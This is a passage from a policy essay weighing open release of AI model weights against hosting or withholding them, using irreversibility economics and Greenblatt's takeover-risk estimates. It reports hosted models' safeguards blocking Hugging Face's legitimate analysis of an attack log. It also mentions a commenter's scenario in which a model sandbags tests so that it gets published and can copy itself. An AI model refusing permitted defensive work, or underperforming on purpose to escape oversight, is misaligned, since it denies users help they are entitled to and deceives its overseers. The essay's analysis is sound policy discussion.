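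Toner proposes treating the gap between the best models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can build defences. Her examples include helping infrastructure companies improve their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring for outbreaks, and stockpiling protective equipment. She supports modest delays to open release because they lengthen the buffer, and better forecasts of dangerous capabilities because they let people start earlier. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had similarly called for work to reduce the harm that AI capabilities cause at a given level of availability, to complement efforts to limit their spread.

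In the three-rate model, such defences could greatly reduce the risk from an open release. If protective measures took one year to arrive instead of ten (*s* = 1 instead of 0.1), the probability of the slow one-shot harm after an open release would be 2.0% instead of 16.7%. That is almost as low as the probability if the AI model were hosted, there were no substitute, and protection took ten years.

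Delay may not be responsible for this gain. Suppose a developer hosts its model, a substitute arrives after a year on average, and by then defenders have raised *s* from 0.1 to 1. The probability of harm is 2.7%, compared with 16.0% if defenders do nothing. If the developer instead publishes immediately and defenders take the same average time to prepare, the probability is still only 3.5%, because a slow harm usually leaves time to prepare after publication too. For a harm ten times as frequent (*h* = 0.2), delay lowers the probability from 28.2% to 22.5%. Delay would help more if defenders needed access to the hosted model to prepare, or if governments took the threat seriously only while they still had time.

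The current gap of three to seven months is short for many of these projects. A software company can fix a flaw within days, but a new vaccine or a stronger power grid takes far longer than the gap allows. Defences can also expose weaknesses before they protect anyone. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open model, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. It used fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users. For software, the time that matters is therefore how long a fix takes to reach users' computers.

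Toner admits that the buffer may be too short, particularly if several new dangers arrive at once or someone finds a way to make models already in circulation much better at hacking. She also limits her argument to misuse. People have long experience of adapting to criminals who use new tools, but none of regaining control from AI systems more capable than themselves, and she is much less hopeful that adaptation would work in that case.

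## Can withholding a model also cause permanent loss?

Withholding a model can cause permanent loss, even though the developer can still publish it later. The developer has good reason to be cautious, since it can never withdraw a model once it has published it, but delay can also do irreversible harm. Suppose that with a model's weights, researchers could finish a drug a year sooner, and that the drug would save 10,000 lives a year. If the developer waits a year before publishing, 10,000 people die who could have lived, and their deaths are as permanent as any that a misused model might cause.

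The size of the loss depends on what the developer does instead of publishing the weights. If researchers can do the same work with a hosted version, withholding the weights causes no deaths. Hosting gives up only the benefits that require the weights themselves, such as retraining the model freely, studying its inner workings, or running it without sending confidential data to anyone. A developer that keeps the model entirely to itself gives up much more.

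### Opposing irreversibilities

The first economists to study irreversible decisions concentrated on lasting damage to nature. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) also considers the sunk costs of complying with regulation. A power company that has to install scrubbers (devices that clean its smoke) can't get the money back if the smoke turns out to be harmless. These sunk costs are a reason to wait before regulating, whereas lasting damage is a reason to regulate now. An ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out both effects, so it can favor regulating too early or too late.

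In an example from Pindyck's *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (2001), a government can stop a pollutant now or wait ten years to decide. Stopping it costs an unrecoverable $2 billion. Companies emit 300,000 tons a year, and each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year. In ten years the government will learn whether the annual damage per ton has fallen to $10 or risen to $30, which are equally likely. The discount rate is 4%.

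If 2% of the pollutant disappears naturally each year, waiting is better than acting now by $87 million, because there is an even chance that the government will never need to spend the $2 billion. An ordinary comparison would favour acting now by $0.5 billion. If only 1% disappears each year, the damage lasts longer, and acting now is better by $162 million. The policy's cost and the government's uncertainty are the same in both cases.

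Greater uncertainty favours waiting in this example. If the later damage could be $0 or $40 a ton instead of $10 or $30, waiting is better by $341 million even at the slower rate of decay. A government that had acted early would regret it more after good news, while one that had waited could still adopt the policy after bad news. A developer that has published a dangerous model has no equivalent option after bad news, so this result doesn't apply to open release.

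### Kolstad's simulation

Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, studied the same tension between emitting less today to avoid lasting harm and spending less on pollution controls that could turn out to be a waste. Dijkstra and van Soest (2003), in *Environmental Uncertainty and Irreversible Investments in Abatement Technology*, summarise such models as implying that policy should be stricter or more lenient depending on which irreversibility matters more. Theory alone can't determine which one that is. Each matters in proportion to how likely people are to regret the step they can't reverse and how much they would lose if they did.

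Kolstad therefore also simulated climate policy in *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* (1996). In the simulation, the accumulation of greenhouse gases had no significant effect on the best policy, and sunk spending on controls had a small effect. Taken at face value, this suggests that governments should worry more about wasting money on controls than about emissions they can't take back.

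In *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design*, Pommeret and Prieur (2009) explain why the irreversibility of damage had no effect in Kolstad's simulation. Emissions there were irreversible only in the sense that they could not fall below zero, and the planner never wanted them to. Pommeret and Prieur's own model, which treats spending on controls differently, gave the opposite result with realistic numbers. With both irreversibilities, it was best to pollute less than with neither.

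The risk of catastrophe can also reverse Kolstad's result. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Global Warming*, Narain and Fisher (1999) let the probability of a permanent catastrophe rise with the amount of greenhouse gas in the atmosphere. They found that greenhouse gas accumulation affected the best level of emissions more than sunk spending did. Kolstad's simulation is therefore evidence about one climate model and doesn't justify discounting lasting damage in general.

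### Does the analogy fit AI models?

Open release resembles pollution in that people learn about the danger after taking a step they can't reverse, while restraint means giving something up in the meantime. But Kolstad's result depended on a planner who never wanted to take anything back. A developer that learned its published model could help someone start a pandemic would want every copy back.

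The loss from withholding a model also differs from the cost of a scrubber, because most of it builds up gradually and stops growing when the developer publishes. Pindyck allows for policies whose costs a government can partly end. If the $2 billion in the example were $80 million a year for as long as the policy lasted, ten years of the policy would cost $0.66 billion in present value and prevent $0.82 billion of damage. Acting now would then be $165 million better than waiting, instead of $87 million worse. The government would never recover the $0.66 billion, but it could stop paying as soon as it got good news.

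The delay caused by a restriction therefore does real harm, but it doesn't usually create an option value that favours publishing, because the developer can prevent further losses of this kind by lifting the restriction. The 10,000 people who die without the drug still count as much as 10,000 victims of misuse, and if there are enough such deaths, the developer should publish. The case against withholding is stronger if some of the loss would continue after the restriction ended.

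A time limit can keep the loss from a restriction from becoming permanent by default. *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation*, a simulation paper by Kolstad, suggests in its abstract that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one because it may lead to more flexibility. A developer could similarly set a date on which it will publish a model unless new evidence of danger appears, so nobody has to campaign to end a restriction that no longer serves a purpose.

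### Greenblatt's case for accepting deaths

An AI takeover, in which humans lose control of the future to AI systems, is the clearest example of a loss that would outlast any restriction. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that open models could make a takeover less likely. Anthropic had just said it couldn't rule out that its model Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological and other weapons of mass destruction. Greenblatt asked whether openly releasing models with that level of capability would be bad.

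Greenblatt estimated that openly releasing such models would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with a world in which nobody published them and hosted models had good safeguards. Most years would have no such deaths, because the figure comes mainly from a small chance of a pandemic like Covid-19, which he says killed around 30 million people. He thought open release would raise the chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1% per year".

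An increase of 0.1 percentage points would cause only 30,000 expected deaths a year, and 100,000 deaths would require an increase of about 0.33 points. Greenblatt mentions even deadlier pandemics and attacks that inspire others, which may explain the difference. He calls the estimate quite uncertain, mainly because nobody knows how many slightly competent bioterrorists there are.

Valuing each life at $1 million to $10 million, he put the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and doubted that the ordinary benefits of open release were that large. His case for release therefore depends on reducing the risk of AI takeover, which he thought was roughly 30% likely. He expected takeover and other AI dangers to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average. Open models could reduce these risks because safety researchers outside AI companies can retrain them, remove their refusals and examine their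 internal workings. Open release could also make the public more aware of what AI can do.

The benefit needed to offset 100,000 deaths a year is small, since 100,000 is 0.00125% of the eight billion people alive. A year of open release would make up for the people it killed if it reduced expected deaths from 20% of humanity to 19.99875%. This low threshold makes the argument forceful but also fragile, because no study could detect an effect that small or show its direction. Greenblatt acknowledged that open models probably do some harm by helping outside researchers advance AI in general. If that harm exceeded the benefits by the same 0.00125 percentage points, open release would cause a net 200,000 expected deaths a year.

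Greenblatt concluded that the benefits probably outweighed the deaths, but he refused to advocate such releases. He called them "a large tax in blood" in exchange for an uncertain reduction in a later risk. He thought a company that published such a model would be acting aggressively and unilaterally, unless an impartial and legitimate body such as a citizens' assembly had made the decision.

He also advised people who worry most about takeover not to campaign against these releases, partly because fighting supporters of open models would damage them politically. He preferred to press companies to keep their safety commitments, to remove virology from training data, and to support better screening of DNA orders. He thought filtering the data might cut the risk by a factor of two or three, and that screening could remove most of it at this level of capability.

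### Objections to the trade

Greenblatt's argument depends on researchers using the large models that are dangerous. A commenter on *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* found little sign that safety researchers used the weights of DeepSeek's big models. They used much smaller ones, with 8 or 32 billion weights, which would become dangerous later and whose developers could remove biology from the training data more cheaply. A respondent agreed that the benefit was uncertain but pointed out that researchers did use a model with 70 billion weights, and predicted that they would move to somewhat larger ones.

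Government researchers use open models. AISI says some of its Model Transparency team's work depends on access to weights. This shows that open models are useful for safety research, but not that researchers need the newest ones. A team studying how models conceal information might learn nearly as much from a year-old model.

Other commenters disputed the number of deaths. One thought 0.1% was too low. Another said that terrorists rarely try to cause as much damage as they can, and someone replied that a few attempts by slightly competent people would be enough to justify such a low probability.

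A more damaging objection is that open release could increase the risk of takeover itself. One commenter suggested that a dangerous model might deliberately perform badly in tests so that its developer would publish it and it could spread by itself. Another worried that a surge of bioterrorism would impair society's judgement at a critical time. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* argues that nearly all the defences proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, assume that bad actors don't have the weights. Since Greenblatt's case depends on a small net reduction in risk, any one of these effects could turn it into an increase.

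He also said the argument would be weaker if AI companies gave safety researchers better access to hosted models, because open release would then have a much smaller advantage. Researchers could get some of the same benefits without anyone giving the weights to bioterrorists. The argument is therefore at least as strong a reason to demand such access as to tolerate open release.

### The levels at which he would change his mind

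Greenblatt expected open release to become harmful once models could survive and copy themselves without human help, or could significantly accelerate AI research, perhaps making progress in algorithms 1.5 times as fast. He was less certain about models that could significantly speed up the development of new biological weapons, but thought releasing them openly would probably be harmful too. He also opposed releases that would reveal important new training methods to rival developers.

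Open models have improved a lot since then. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found GLM-5.2 similar in overall capability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a hosted model released six months earlier. GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, is much better at hacking. Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic test in which models tried to take full control of a program by exploiting its flaws. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of trials and Anthropic's restricted model Claude Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded. According to Z.ai's own results, reported by Axios, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known software flaws, higher than Fable 5.

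Hacking matters to Greenblatt's second level because a model trying to copy itself might have to break into computers to run on. But none of these tests shows whether an open model can sustain itself that way, how much it speeds up AI research, or whether it can help design a new pathogen. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* describes tests of a different danger, in which models were given intelligence and weapons-development tasks. The open models were behind the best hosted ones on those tasks but often still reached worrying levels.

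Open models are only about three to seven months behind hosted models, so they will probably reach Greenblatt's levels within a year of them, if they haven't already. He doesn't appear to have published a revised estimate since June 2025. A developer that wanted to use his argument for an open release in late 2026 would first have to show that its model is below all these levels, and a high score for general ability or a low score for hacking wouldn't be enough.

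### Defenders who get less help than attackers

Withholding can also leave defenders with worse tools than their attackers. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff tried to use hosted models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. The log was full of real attack commands, and the hosts' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Fortune (2026) identified the hosted models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

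Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own computers, and did in hours what would usually have taken days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen passwords and keys in the log on its own systems. In a live attack, a delay of days could give an intruder time to take confidential records, which can't be made secret again. The security researcher Joshua Saxe complained more broadly, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, that defenders couldn't use Anthropic's best model, Mythos, just as attackers gained access to open models that were nearly as good.

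A group of technology companies made the same case that July in an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories, more than 270 by August 3, argued that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers, but conceded that altered versions of a published model are difficult to trace or reverse. Anthropic replied that wide access might help attackers more, particularly in biology, because a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while making and distributing a vaccine would take years. The company opposed a ban on open models but wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or hosted.

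The best answer to the complaint about defenders is to give them controlled access. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI later added Hugging Face to a programme for trusted cyber defenders. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Z.ai gave vetted security partners GLM-5.3 two weeks before publishing the weights. A host can also correct an overcautious safeguard once it knows about the problem, so this loss needn't continue.

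Controlled access helps only defenders who have it before they need it. Even Hugging Face, a well-known AI company, got into OpenAI's programme only after the attack. A volunteer who maintains small but widely used software may not know such programmes exist. Commey's model reflects this difficulty by letting defenders find substitutes more slowly than sophisticated attackers. Hosts could reduce the problem by approving hospitals, public agencies and software maintainers in advance. Hosts would also have to let some of these defenders run a model privately, because an organisation under attack may be unable to send its logs to another company.

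Even so, Hugging Face used a model whose hacking ability matched that of a hosted model from February, and didn't need a newly published frontier model. This suggests that developers can preserve much of the benefit to defenders by publishing weights some months late, although that may not hold when attackers have a better model.

### Power that a later release can't take back

The more lasting loss would be a concentration of power. If only a few companies control the most capable AI, they might use it to gain money and political influence, then use those to keep everyone else from catching up. The worst outcome would be a regime that nobody could ever overthrow. That could be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, and publishing the weights afterward would not help.

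The companies that signed the July letter warned that relying on a few closed models weakens competition and creates single points of failure. The programmer who writes as antirez made a stronger, political objection. He thinks AI could cause human extinction, but he sees the danger in a few chief executives making hard choices for humanity without the background or legitimacy to do so. Scott Alexander's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published in August 2026, compares people who own their AI to "free yeomen" and people who depend on a company's permission to serfs.

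Alexander nevertheless has a strong reply, which is that people with open weights can use a model but can't build the next one the way a leading laboratory can. The laboratory keeps its chips, staff and unreleased models whether or not it publishes an older one. Publishing a model also helps powerful organisations, since those with the most computers can run the most copies. Anthropic mainly fears that an authoritarian government will use AI to gain permanent military superiority, and it notes that the most dangerous model for this purpose might be one trained in secret. Another developer couldn't prevent that by publishing its own model.

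Open models give some protection against a company that abuses its position. If a company cut off a newspaper that had criticised it, the newspaper could switch to an open model on its own computers, even one that was several months behind. But existing open models already offer much of this protection. They therefore reduce both the benefit and the marginal risk of a new open release, and a developer that counts only one of these reductions will misjudge the release.

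Alexander is neutral about open weights and would rather wait for a small disaster than campaign for a ban now. He expects governments to act quickly once criminals have used open models for a major hack or a minor biological attack. But a ban at that point would be too late if somebody had already published a model capable of mass killing. Alexander acknowledges that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so fast, that no small attack may come in time to serve as a warning.

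Controlled access does less to address concentrated power than to help defenders, because the company still chooses who gets access and can revoke it later. It would help more if someone independent made those choices, much as Greenblatt wanted an impartial body to decide on dangerous releases. Competition law and public oversight could also limit what a company does with its lead, without giving its model to everyone.

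Withholding a model is usually easier to reverse than publishing it, but this is least reliable when a company gains power by keeping its weights private. Someone has to be both able and willing to lift the restriction, and such a company has a growing reason not to publish. A government that wants the option to open up access later would need legal authority to require it, and would have to get that authority before the company became powerful enough to refuse.
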